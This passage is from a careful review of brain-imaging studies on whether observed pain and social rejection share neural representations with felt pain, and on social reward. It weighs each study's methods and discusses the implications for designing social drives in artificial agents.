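Neither signature did reliably better than chance on the other kind of pain. Their weights were also almost uncorrelated across 104,360 voxels (r = −0.03). The felt-pain signature relied most on the insula, the dACC and an area that processes touch. The observed-pain signature relied on the amygdala and on areas that are active when people consider what others think and want.

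The pictures had still activated the usual regions, since the standard analysis showed the familiar overlap in the anterior insula and dACC. Within that overlap, however, the two signatures' weights were negatively correlated. Krishnan and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on each participant's insula and dACC, and patterns that tracked felt pain there did not track observed pain, or vice versa.

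A classifier could distinguish arm pain from leg pain using brain activity, with 93% accuracy for both felt and observed pain. It used the body maps in the sensory cortex and insula for felt pain, but areas nearer the middle of the frontal lobe for observed pain. The sight of a crushed foot therefore did not seem to activate the observer's own foot area.

Other data support the felt-pain signature. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, Van Oudenhove, Kragel and colleagues (2020) applied it to 165 people who experienced heat, pressure or the stretching of an internal organ, and it responded in 98% of them. In a separate comparison with negative emotion and difficult mental tasks, it had 73% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which gives a Bayes factor of about 9. The observed-pain signature did not match the brain's response to real pain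 in the main sample, where the correlation was very slightly negative.

The observed-pain signature has been tested less. In a second sample of 15 people, who only looked at the pictures without imagining themselves in them, it scored higher for pictures than for electric shocks in 11 of them (73%), which could easily be due to chance.

With 28 participants, a result "at chance" is also imprecise. The 64% in the table is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%, so the observed-pain signature may respond a little to felt pain. Visual activity may have lowered the 32%. The pictures strongly activated visual areas, which have negative weights in the felt-pain signature, and worse injuries might have activated them more. That could have hidden a small rise in the insula, but the separate classifiers for the insula and dACC, which excluded visual areas, found no such rise.

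### Patterns shared between people

In the same year, a study co-authored by Singer seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, scanned 19 women. Each woman received painful or painless electric shocks and disgusting or neutral tastes, and on other trials saw a friend receive them. The researchers matched the shocks and tastes for unpleasantness. The women also played the Ultimatum Game, with some offers made to them and others to the friend.

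A classifier trained to recognize one unpleasant event from activity in the left anterior insula and mid-cingulate could often recognize another. When trained on a woman's own pain, it could detect her friend's pain, her own disgust and her friend's disgust. It could also detect unfair offers, largely regardless of whose money was at stake.

In the right anterior insula, by contrast, classifiers could recognize pain, disgust and unfairness when trained on the same kind of event, but what they learned rarely carried over to another kind of event or from the woman to her friend. The region evidently responded with a different pattern in each case.

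In the left insula and mid-cingulate, the pattern of activity for unfair offers resembled the patterns for disgust and pain about equally. If unfair offers disgusted people, it should have resembled disgust more. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore interpret the shared pattern as general unpleasantness, though they note that it could also reflect arousal or the importance of the event, because they included no exciting pleasant events for comparison.

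The shared patterns were reliable but weak. The researchers measured classifier performance with d′, which is zero for guessing, and most successful transfers scored from about 0.2 to slightly above 0.3. At a d′ of 0.3, a classifier with no bias toward either answer is right about 56% of the time. When it labels a single trial unpleasant, the Bayes factor in favor of that label is only about 1.3.

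### How both results can hold

The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Krishnan and colleagues also searched 181,129 small regions for a pattern that carried over between felt and observed pain. No region passed the correction for that many tests, but in the best one, predicted and actual ratings correlated at about 0.13. A d′ of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.15. A local pattern this weak could easily show up in a test of three regions chosen in advance but be missed in a search of the whole brain. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that "there may be weak shared pattern information".

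A whole-brain signature would also tend to miss such a pattern. The training algorithm is designed to predict the ratings as well as possible, so if areas for thinking about other minds predict observed pain well, a faint signal in the insula is likely to get little weight. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the most sensitive way to find shared activity, and that training one signature on both kinds of pain would be better suited to finding it.

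The classifiers also had different tasks. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues' classifiers separated unpleasant events from neutral ones, so anything that accompanies unpleasantness could help, whereas the signatures had to rank three levels of pain. Krishnan and colleagues object that a pattern which also responds to disgust and unfairness isn't a pain pattern, and Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues would agree. They also complain that many earlier studies looked only for similarities, although Lamm's 2011 meta-analysis had reported "more differences than similarities".

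The social situation differed too. A woman who sees a friend get a shock has a real person to worry about, whereas someone who looks at a photograph of a stranger's foot and imagines it is their own may not be empathizing with anyone.

### A third pattern

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) returned to the question with a much larger sample in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*. They scanned 238 people who simply looked at photographs of limbs being injured, faces in pain, and harmless versions of both. A classifier trained on brain responses to all the photographs distinguished the painful ones from the harmless ones 91% of the time.

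Zhou and colleagues then applied this pattern to scans of 33 other people who had received painful heat. The pattern distinguished high from low heat in 94% of them, and its score rose with their pain ratings (r = 0.51). So a pattern trained on observed pain predicted felt pain, which the signature from Krishnan and colleagues could not do.

General arousal is an unlikely explanation. The pattern correctly distinguished upsetting scenes without pain from neutral ones only 59% of the time. Yet viewers in separate samples had rated the upsetting scenes about 3.1 points more arousing on a nine-point scale, the same difference as between injured and uninjured limbs. A pattern trained on the upsetting scenes also failed to predict heat pain.

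The most consistent shared area was the mid-insula, which lies behind the anterior part that earlier studies had emphasized. The mid-insula receives pain signals from the body, and stimulating it electrically can cause pain. The pattern still separated high from low heat in 88% of people when limited to the mid-insula, but patterns confined to that area identified painful photographs only 60% to 71% of the time.

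The pattern surprisingly did better on heat than on the photographs it was trained on, probably because heat pain raises activity across most of the insula, as Kwon and colleagues found. Any pattern whose weights there are positive on balance will score higher as the heat increases, whether or not it has captured anything specific to pain, which makes the result less impressive. Predicting felt pain from observed pain is also easier than the reverse, because the response to seeing pain is much fainter. It would be more convincing if a pattern trained on felt pain could predict how much pain people see.

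The patterns from the two studies correlated at only 0.04, although both groups had trained theirs to detect observed pain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from their larger sample and from the instructions, since their participants just looked, while participants in the earlier study imagined and rated. The low correlation weakens one argument for separate systems. If two patterns for observed pain can be almost uncorrelated, a near-zero correlation between a felt-pain and an observed-pain pattern doesn't show that they measure different processes. The failure of each signature to predict the other kind of pain is better evidence for separate systems.

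The researchers don't form two separate camps, either. Tor Wager, who helped to create the felt-pain signature, is an author of both papers.

### Changing the observer's own pain

If felt and observed pain share a mechanism, a treatment that dulls one should dull the other. Markus Rütgen, Lamm and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who felt less pain after a placebo painkiller also reported less empathy for someone else's pain. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids, eliminated both effects.

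An intervention like this is stronger evidence than overlapping activity. But a placebo works through belief, and someone who believes that a pill makes shocks milder may also judge another person's shocks to be less painful. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) raise this objection to their own laboratory's work in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*. They add that other laboratories have not yet replicated the placebo studies, although another group has reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen.

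Their new experiment tried to remove the role of belief. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, and told them that both pills were meant to improve the brain scan. Naltrexone blocks the body's own painkillers, so it should have made shocks hurt more and increased empathy. Instead, people rated their own pain lower on naltrexone (by 0.43 standard deviations) and found it less unpleasant to see the other person shocked (by 0.36). Their estimates of how much the other person was suffering did not change reliably, and the drug did not affect how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

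Braunstein and colleagues see the two drops as a sign of a shared opioid mechanism, since the ratings fell together. This is weak support, because the theory had predicted that the ratings would rise. People who felt calmer or duller on the drug might also have given lower ratings to anything unpleasant. The scans could have helped settle this, but a technical fault made them unusable.

Studies that reduced people's own pain in other ways have had mixed results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports the effect in its title, and *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* found that a placebo lowered activity in the posterior insula, a region that Singer's experiment had linked only to pain people felt themselves. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), from the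 same Vienna laboratory as Rütgen's work, found no reduction specific to the sensory side of pain. If placebo pain relief does lower empathy, it probably does so by changing how bad the pain seems.

### Electrodes in the insula

Some epilepsy patients have electrodes placed in their brains before surgery, which let researchers measure neural activity more directly than blood oxygen does. Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, recorded from 85 sites in the insulae of seven patients. The patients watched two-second clips of a woman's face as she received a shock, or of her hand as a belt hit it, and rated her pain.

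At 27 sites in the insula, fast electrical activity was higher when the patient thought the woman in the clip was in more pain. This kind of activity is closely tied to the firing of nearby neurons, so the insula's response to others' pain includes local firing as well as any input from elsewhere. Activity began to track the ratings about 0.14 seconds after the slap or shock, but at first only for the hand clips. The face clips had an effect a few tenths of a second later, perhaps because an expression takes time to form. Some sites responded to only one type of clip.

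The experiment did not test the patients' responses to their own pain, so it can't show whether the same sites respond to both felt and observed pain. The best evidence for shared responses comes from the cingulate. Soyman and colleagues mention an earlier recording of a single neuron there that fired when a patient saw someone's finger being pricked, and *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes pain-related cingulate neurons that responded to both felt and observed stimuli. A few such neurons would prove that sharing occurs, but not that it is common.

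The insula and cingulate may also respond differently. In *Intracranial EEG signals disentangle multi-areal neural dynamics of vicarious pain perception*, the sight of others' pain increased beta-rhythm brain activity in the anterior cingulate and decreased it in the anterior insula and amygdala. An fMRI map that shows the same response in both regions would miss this difference.

### People who feel the pain they see

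Perhaps only some people share others' pain, and group averages hide their responses. Up to a quarter of people say they feel pain in their own body when they see someone hurt. In *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) compared 40 such people with 25 who report no such pain. An arrow showed whether the participant or the experimenter would get a shock, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed how strong it would be. The experimenter only pretended to receive shocks.

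Standard fMRI maps did not differ between people who feel others' pain and those who don't. However, classifiers using activity in the regions that respond to pain were less accurate at identifying whose turn it was in people who feel others' pain. In the left sensory cortex, a classifier trained on responses to the experimenter's pain was also more accurate at identifying these participants' own pain.

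Across all participants, a classifier trained on felt pain could detect the experimenter's pain in the right insula and in the cingulate on both sides. This is the harder direction, in which the felt-pain signature had failed. But the same lightning bolts appeared on both kinds of trial, so the classifier may have learned the brain's response to seeing two or three bolts instead of one, which it could then detect whoever got the shock.

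The reverse test was also puzzling, because classifiers trained on responses to the experimenter's pain recognized the participants' own pain better than chance but were at chance in recognizing her pain on new trials. The response to felt pain is stronger, which probably makes it easier for even a poor classifier to detect, as with the heat data from Zhou and colleagues.

### What Byrnes's circuit predicts

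*Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a circuit in which the cortex's representation of feelings briefly reflects what another person seems to feel instead of the state of the observer's own body. This representation and the predictor that takes it as input should therefore respond to other people's pain, while the areas that receive signals from the body mostly should not.

The findings on bodily sensation largely fit Byrnes's model. In Singer's experiment, the posterior insula and sensory cortex responded only to felt pain. In the scans by Krishnan and colleagues, activity in the observer's own body maps didn't depend on whether the injury was to a hand or a foot. The placebo effect in the posterior insula is an exception. The overall fit doesn't favor Byrnes's model over the view that people work out others' pain by reasoning, because that view makes the same prediction.

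The felt-pain signature did not rise with worse injuries, which is the finding that fits Byrnes's model least well. If observers reuse a pattern learned from their own pain, it should rise when someone else's pain looks worse. There are two reasons not to count this as a refutation. The compassion and spite circuit uses a predictor of displeasure in general, so what Byrnes describes is closer to the faint pattern that Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues found for pain, disgust and unfairness alike than to a signature for pain alone. The pictures also may not have triggered the social attention reflex much, because they showed only hands and feet. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that attending to someone's deformities instead of their face can keep the observer from reacting to them as a person.

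Timing is an even bigger problem. If the simulation lasts 0.3 seconds and happens once while a picture is shown for 11 seconds, it would add less than 3% of the signal that an equally strong response lasting all 11 seconds would add. If it happened every second, it would add only about 30%. An fMRI experiment of this design could easily miss the simulation, so not finding it would be only weak evidence against the theory. For the same reason, the strong, lasting signals that scanners do detect when people see pain probably come mostly from something else.

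Electrodes record fast enough to test the circuit's timing. They showed that the insula began to track the woman's pain within a fraction of a second, as the circuit requires, but almost any quick reaction to a slap would start that soon. The result doesn't count for or against the circuit until someone records felt and observed displeasure at the same sites.

People born unable to feel pain offer another test, because a predictor of pain would have had no real pain to learn from in them. Yet *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* cites work in which the insula and cingulate of such patients still responded to scenes of others in pain. This is only weak evidence against a reused predictor of pain, since the patients also recruited prefrontal areas and may have inferred the pain by reasoning. It barely tests a predictor of displeasure, which could have learned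 from hunger, bad smells or grief. Li and colleagues cite findings that such patients greatly underestimate others' pain when there are no emotional cues, and that their empathy-related activity is then weaker. That fits the idea that they lack something other people learn from their own pain.

The interpretation of the drug and placebo results depends on where each treatment acts. Because the predictor learned long before the experiment, a treatment that only stops pain signals from reaching the brain, such as an anesthetic injected into the arm, should leave its response to a friend's pain unchanged. A treatment that acts on the learned representation or the predictor should reduce both the observer's own pain and the response to a friend's pain. Rütgen's placebo result fits the circuit if the placebo acts in this second way. Comparing an anesthetic injection in the arm with a placebo pill,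 matched for how much they reduce the observer's own pain, would test this.

#### Reading a feeling or having one

Byrnes's model includes a rival explanation for the shared unpleasantness in the left insula. The model has at least two predictors of arousal. One, which Byrnes guesses is in the amygdala, learns from what the observer sees to predict that a meeting with a tyrannical boss will be stressful *for the observer*. Another uses the representation of feelings and responds if the boss seems stressed. If displeasure works the same way, a woman who sees her friend get a shock may be registering the friend's displeasure, or she may dislike the sight. She would probably call the experience unpleasant in both cases.

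Experiments can separate a signal of the other person's feelings from a signal of the observer's own discomfort only when the observer's reaction to the sight differs from what the other person feels. For example, a friend might happily eat something that disgusts the observer, or a surgeon might cut into a completely numb hand. A signal that tracks the other person's feelings should show pleasure in the first case and no pain in the second, while a signal of the observer's own discomfort should be negative in both. The experiments above mostly pair a person in pain with a sight that is itself unpleasant, so they can't separate the two signals.

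Byrnes and Millidge both expect reuse, so even clear evidence of it would not settle their dispute. They disagree about whether the response would fade with experience if no special circuit protected it. Krishnan and colleagues found that neither signature's response changed systematically over the trials of a session. A response that persisted through dozens of injuries would fit Byrnes's account if it came from the reused predictor, but there is no sign that the observer's own pain trained the observed-pain signature.

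## Is social exclusion processed as pain?

People describe rejection as an injury when they speak of "hurt feelings". One influential theory holds that this is almost literally true, because the distress of separation evolved on top of the older system for physical pain to keep young mammals close to their caregivers. A designer who accepted this theory might give an artificial agent one distress signal for both injury and rejection. The theory became famous largely because of one small brain-imaging experiment.

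Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003), in *Does Rejection Hurt?*, scanned 13 people during Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant and two other players toss a virtual ball. The participants believed the other players were real people in other scanners, but a program controlled them. Everyone had three scans in the same order. The experimenters said a technical fault was keeping the participant's scanner from connecting, so in the first scan participants only watched the others play. In the second they played normally. In the third they received seven throws and then none for about 45 throws. Afterwards they rated how excluded and distressed they had felt.

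The dACC was more active during exclusion than during normal play, and people with a larger increase reported more distress (a correlation of 0.88). An area low in the right frontal lobe was also more active, but people with more activity there reported less distress. Earlier studies had linked the dACC to the unpleasantness of physical pain, and the frontal area to controlling it. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social and physical pain share a basis in the brain, and that the dACC is involved in the distress while the frontal area reduces it.

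The technical-fault scan makes this conclusion less convincing. The dACC was also more active when people were waiting for the connection than when they were playing, although nobody had rejected them. The peak activity was less than three millimeters from the peak for exclusion, and the statistical evidence for it was slightly stronger. Eisenberger and colleagues suggested that the mere appearance of exclusion is enough to activate the dACC. They couldn't check whether people were distressed while waiting, because asking would have spoiled the cover story.

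A simpler explanation is that the result reflects not playing, since both comparisons subtract a scan in which people were playing from one in which they weren't. Eisenberger and colleagues argued that attention can't explain the result, since playing should take more attention than watching. But people who aren't playing may also be bored, impatient or thinking about something else.

The correlation of 0.88 is also suspiciously high. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, pointed out that many such correlations are higher than the reliability of the measurements should allow. If repeated brain measurements correlate at 0.7 with each other, and repeated questionnaires at 0.8, the expected correlation between the two measurements would be only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.7 × 0.8), even if distress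 and brain activity were perfectly related.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict statistical thresholds. With 13 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.68 to pass the threshold that Eisenberger and colleagues used. If the true correlation were 0.3, any estimate that passed would be more than twice the true value.

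### Does exclusion reliably activate the dACC?

Meta-analyses have disagreed, partly because they searched different areas of the brain. Rotge and colleagues pooled 46 studies of rejection, exclusion and loss, with 940 participants, but looked only at the anterior cingulate. They found activity in the dACC and in two parts further forward and lower down. Eisenberger (2015), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the role of the anterior cingulate cortex in social pain*, welcomed this as evidence that the dACC responds to social pain. But a search limited to the anterior cingulate can't show whether exclusion activates that region more consistently than the rest of the brain. Rotge and colleagues also found that Cyberball activated the dACC less than other social pain tasks.

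Whole-brain meta-analyses in 2013 and 2017 found no reliable dACC activity during exclusion. The largest, *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network* (Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng, 2021), pooled 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants and also found none, even with a more lenient threshold. There was still none when the analysis included only the 20 studies in which participants had reported significantly more distress after exclusion. This suggests that the absence isn't simply because being excluded by strangers in a computer game doesn't upset people enough.

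Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng also checked where individual studies had found activity. Fourteen studies reported it in the dACC, but in six of them the peak was outside the region's boundaries in a standard atlas. Another four had a peak inside the boundaries but reported it under another name. According to the abstract, fewer than 15% of the studies had a peak in the dACC. Based on the detailed counts, it could be as many as 12 of the 53 (23%), but either way most studies had no peak there.

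Despite these results, the dACC may respond weakly to exclusion, because a meta-analysis of peaks can miss a response that rarely passes the threshold in a single study. But the response doesn't appear regularly enough for a designer to use it as a validation target.

The areas that did appear consistently were the ventral anterior cingulate (below and in front of the dACC), the posterior cingulate, the inferior and superior frontal gyri, the right posterior insula and a visual area. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng note that several of these belong to the default network, regions that are active when people reminisce or think about themselves and others. They suggest that excluded players are wondering why the others are leaving them out.

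This is also a reverse inference, with modest support. When Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng compared their map with Neurosynth's maps for 1,335 terms, the best match was "social", with a correlation of only 0.18. The posterior insula is one of the areas most closely associated with physical pain, so its presence gives the pain theory some support.

The results also depended on how the researchers ran the game. Studies with one round of inclusion and one of exclusion, as in the original experiment, did not reliably find activity in the ventral cingulate or posterior insula. The findings of activity in those areas came from studies that alternated between including and excluding the participant.

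#### Watching as the comparison

Labek and Viviani (2024), in *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, repeated Cyberball with 26 people and compared being excluded with both watching and playing the game. They used arterial spin labeling, a scan that magnetically tags blood on its way to the brain and measures how much arrives. This method can compare states that last for minutes, such as feeling left out, whereas ordinary fMRI works best when conditions alternate quickly.

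Exclusion increased blood flow in the inferior frontal gyrus and ventral cingulate compared with playing, as the meta-analyses would predict. There was no effect in the dACC, even without correction for multiple tests. But the method is less sensitive toward the top of the brain, so it could more easily have missed a small response in the dACC than in the ventral cingulate.

Mostly the same areas were active when people only watched. Exclusion produced somewhat more activity than watching in the inferior frontal gyrus and ventral cingulate, but the difference was significant only when Labek and Viviani restricted the search to those two regions (p values of about 0.03). Most of the usual "exclusion" response may therefore come from not playing, and a small part from being left out.

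An earlier experiment with the same type of scan shows that the game can make players feel excluded without increasing activity in the dACC. Kiefer, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Neural signatures of bullying experience and social rejection in teenagers*, scanned 24 schoolchildren. Their average rating of how much they belonged fell from 4.6 to 1.4 out of 5 when the other players excluded them. Activity increased in the lower and front parts of the anterior cingulate and in two frontal areas. Teenagers who had been bullied more had larger increases in the left inferior frontal gyrus and the lowest part of the anterior cingulate. Years of experience may therefore affect the response, which makes it harder to treat as the direct output of an innate circuit.

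### Heartbreak and heat

Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*, recruited people who had recently been through an unwanted breakup, because losing a partner hurts more than being left out of a ball game. Participants looked at a photograph of their ex-partner while thinking about the rejection, and in another task received painful heat on the arm. Both tasks activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which process the bodily sensation of pain. Previously, the theory that exclusion is processed as pain had concerned only the unpleasantness of pain.

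To show that these areas are specific to pain, Kross and colleagues checked the areas' locations against a database of more than 500 published studies. At some locations, up to 88% of the studies that reported activity were about physical pain, but that percentage depends on how many pain studies the database contained. If photographs of an ex-partner activate an area, either rejection shares a bodily representation with pain or the area is less specific to pain than the database suggested.

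Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), including Kross and Tor Wager, who both worked on the 2011 paper, revised that paper's interpretation in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*. They reanalyzed the scans of the original 40 participants together with those of 20 new participants. People rated the heat and the photographs as about equally unpleasant, so a difference in intensity could not easily explain a difference in brain activity.

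Woo and colleagues trained one classifier to recognize heat pain and another to recognize rejection, and tested each on people whose data had not been used to train it. The table shows their accuracy in forced choices between two conditions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Painful heat or warmth | Ex-partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pain | 92% | 59% |
| Rejection | 59% | 80% |

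Neither classifier detected the other experience reliably better than chance. But the test favored finding separate patterns, because the researchers had trained the heat classifier not to respond to the ex-partner photographs and the rejection classifier not to respond to painful heat. The observed accuracy of 59% is also compatible with a true accuracy of up to 72%.

Classifiers limited to small regions were a fairer test, because they were trained only to separate heat from warmth, or ex-partners from friends, and nothing in that training discouraged a shared pattern. In the dACC, anterior insula and dorsal posterior insula, they could identify the experience they were trained on but not the other one. Woo and colleagues then trained new classifiers on part of the dACC. These were right 85% of the time for heat and 71% for rejection, but performed at chance when each was tested on the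 other experience. The chance results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had picked that part of the dACC for its lack of transfer between heat and rejection. But heat and rejection patterns were also uncorrelated in a version of the dACC that they had not picked this way.

Some regions did have a shared pattern, including the striatum, the posterior cingulate and the right temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other minds. None of them is a main target of pain signals from the body. Woo and colleagues suggest the shared patterns reflect memory, motivation or social reasoning.

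The conclusion changed because the researchers analyzed the same kind of data in more detail, not because they added 20 people. The 2011 analysis showed that both experiences raised activity in the same place, but the 2014 analysis found different patterns of activity within that place. Reliably different patterns can't come from identical activity, although similar patterns could still have come from different neurons in the same voxels. The 2014 analysis could still have missed weak sharing, as could the experiments on observed pain.

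The words participants used afterwards also suggest that "pain" is an incomplete description of heartbreak. When they described their thoughts about their ex-partner, 40% of their negative emotion words were about sadness, 23% about anger and 10% about pain. Only 23% of participants used a pain word.

The other main evidence for the pain theory is that acetaminophen can reduce the distress of rejection and that the body's own opioids respond to both rejection and pain. Woo and colleagues reply that these chemicals may regulate the response to unpleasant events in general. If so, a drug could weaken both experiences even if the brain represents them separately.

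#### More than one kind of social pain

"Social pain" may not be a single thing either. In *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025) showed 65 people short videos of others being excluded or separated from someone close to them, then repeated the experiment with 35 more people. The results concern empathy, since participants watched these events rather than experienced them.

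One classifier told exclusion from separation 97% of the time in the second group. Another, trained to recognize exclusion, told it from inclusion 97% of the time but told videos of separation from videos of companionship only 59% of the time. A classifier trained on separation did somewhat better when applied to exclusion and inclusion, at 69%. The two experiences therefore seem to share some activity but differ a great deal, though part of the difference may come from what the videos showed. If the same is true when people are excluded or separated themselves, a designer can't assume that a signal fitted to exclusion will also work for grief or homesickness.

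### Is the dACC "selective for pain"?

The original argument depended on what dACC activity means, but that activity is ambiguous. Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011), in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control*, reviewed evidence that negative emotion, pain and mental control all activate an overlapping part of the cingulate. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, accepted that many tasks activate the dACC, but argued that researchers should instead ask which mental process is most likely when it is active. They tried to answer that question with a much larger body of data from Neurosynth.

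The database then held 10,903 studies. Lieberman and Eisenberger chose eight points along the middle of the dACC and looked up z-scores for how strongly activity at each was associated with the words "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". "Pain" passed their threshold at seven of the points, "conflict" at one, and the other two words at none. At all seven points, "pain" also had a significantly higher z-score than each of the other words. They concluded that pain is the best psychological description of what the dACC does.

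They also argued that other researchers had found the region so unselective because much of the activity that papers attribute to the dACC is actually just above it, in areas that help prepare movements. For example, they said the 2011 Neurosynth paper appeared to have used a point in those areas when it reported that dACC activity was not selective for pain, emotion or working memory.

This is a reasonable anatomical objection, but it also applies to the 2003 Cyberball experiment. The peak that correlated at 0.88 with distress is about 9 millimeters from the point that Lieberman and Eisenberger place outside the dACC, and about 13 millimeters from one of their pain-selective points. This comparison is rough because studies don't always use the same coordinate system, but Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, also says that the 2003 activity wasn't in the pain-related part of the dACC.

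Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, had the more basic objection that Lieberman and Eisenberger had compared z-scores instead of calculating how likely each process was given the activity. A z-score can be high even for a weak association. Only about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth used the word "pain", compared with 18% for "motor". At these frequencies, for most of the dACC, a study reporting activity there was at most 10% likely to be about pain. "Motor" was substantially more likely, although "pain" had the higher z-score in most of the region.

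Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016), in *Pain in the ACC?*, checked this without relying on automatic word counts. They found 647 studies with activity within 8 millimeters of one of the seven pain-selective points, and Wager and members of his laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240. Of these, only 12% were about pain, while 50% were about cognition and 20% about social or emotional processes. Recordings from individual cells had also shown that only a small minority of dACC neurons are related to pain.

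Lieberman and Eisenberger replied online that by "selective" they meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other processes they had considered, not that only pain activates it. This claim is much weaker than their paper's title suggests, and it depends on which other processes are considered. In the title of a formal response, *Reply to Wager et al.*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) called for probabilities with "fair priors".

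Fair priors have some merit. Few studies in Neurosynth are about pain because few imaging researchers study it, which has little to do with how often people are in pain. Yarkoni himself says the 3.5% prior is probably no better a guide to real life than the 50% prior on Neurosynth's website.

The two sides disagree more about how likely pain was before the scan than about the evidence, so activity at the same point can look like good evidence of pain to one side and poor evidence to the other. If a study has a 3.5% chance of being about pain before anyone sees the scan, and a 12% chance once the scan shows activity at this point, the Bayes factor is about 4. Starting from 50%, the same evidence would raise the probability of pain to about 79%. These are only estimates, because the 3.5% comes from counting words and the 12% from reading abstracts.

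Neither starting point is right for Cyberball. Players receive no painful stimulus, so the probability that they are in physical pain is close to zero before the scan, and no amount of dACC activity would raise it much. The theory is that exclusion uses the same machinery as pain. Testing this requires knowing how often exclusion would activate the dACC if the theory is true and how often if it is false, and studies of burns and electric shocks can't provide either number.

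### Other explanations for the exclusion response

When the other players suddenly stop throwing the ball to the participant, they reject the participant and also violate the participant's expectations. Somerville and colleagues separated the two in 2006 and found that the dACC responded to violated expectations, while the ventral cingulate responded to whether other people accepted the participant. Eisenberger cites two experiments, from 2012 and 2014, in which the dACC still responded to rejection after the researchers controlled for expectation, so surprise may not explain all of the dACC's response.

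Rotge and colleagues' meta-analysis provides a hint that surprise explains some of the dACC activity. Longer periods of inclusion and exclusion went with more activity, perhaps because people who have been receiving the ball for longer expect it more strongly. Eisenberger suggests instead that repeated short exclusions make participants suspect a trick. A better test would be to have the other players suddenly throw the participant nearly every ball, which would be as unexpected as exclusion but wouldn't make anyone feel rejected.

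Excluded players may also be trying to work out what the others intend, which would fit both the default network and the frontal activity. Neither reconsidering a social interaction that isn't going as expected nor working out the meaning of an ambiguous word has to be unpleasant, but Labek and Viviani note that the inferior frontal gyrus is active during both.

Even people who feel hurt may be doing several things at once. Eisenberger lists noticing the rejection, reacting to it, explaining it and controlling the reaction, and adds that some players aren't convinced by the game or don't care what strangers do. She therefore argues that researchers should always measure how participants felt. Those measurements would help, but they wouldn't show which process a brain region carries out, because someone who is more upset probably also has more to explain and control.

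*The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers* suggests that the dACC also has a role in putting up with unfair treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply signals social pain.

### An agent built in 2004

Suppose a designer had read the Cyberball paper in 2004 and decided to give an artificial agent a "social pain" component that matched the dACC. The designer would have the agent play through the same three scans and check whether the component was active when the dACC was. The table compares three possible components with the published result.

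| What the component responds to | Waiting for the connection | Normal play | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other players rejecting the agent | low | low | high |
| Throws that the agent expected but didn't get | low | low | high, then fading |
| Not taking part in the game | high | low | high |
| **dACC in 2003** | high | low | high |

The best match is the component that responds to not taking part, which is not social. A component that responded only to real rejection would not match, because it would stay low while the agent waited for a connection. The designer could make it match by having it respond to anything that looks like exclusion, as Eisenberger and colleagues proposed for the brain, but the agent would then be distressed whenever it watched others play.

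The designer might also have built many versions of the agent and adjusted them until the component's activity correlated with reported distress at 0.88, as in the study. That would have favored versions with a social component, since a signal for not taking part would be the same in everyone who sat out. But the 0.88 figure was almost certainly inflated, so the designer would have been fitting the agents partly to chance differences among 13 people.

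The ventral cingulate was also active when Labek and Viviani's participants were only watching, so switching to that area after the 2021 meta-analysis would not have solved the problem. A more useful target would be the difference between being excluded and watching, because the agent isn't playing in either case. In the human data, that difference is small and only just statistically significant.

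## Do people find cooperation and approval rewarding in themselves?

In Byrnes's model, the circuit that makes a friend's displeasure unpleasant also makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. People should therefore enjoy a partner's goodwill even when it brings them nothing else. This is hard to test because goodwill usually brings other benefits. Partners who cooperate earn more, and people who are liked get help, jobs and invitations. A brain response to cooperation could reflect either an innate social reward or a learned prediction of those benefits.

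### Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation*, Rilling, Gutman and colleagues (2002) scanned a total of 36 women in two experiments as they played the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually for 20 rounds with the same partner. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other player got nothing.

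In both experiments, the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex responded more to mutual cooperation than to the average of the other three outcomes. If their activity had tracked only the money from each round, it should have been highest when a player exploited her partner, since that paid $3. In interviews after the scan, most of the women said mutual cooperation was the most satisfying outcome.

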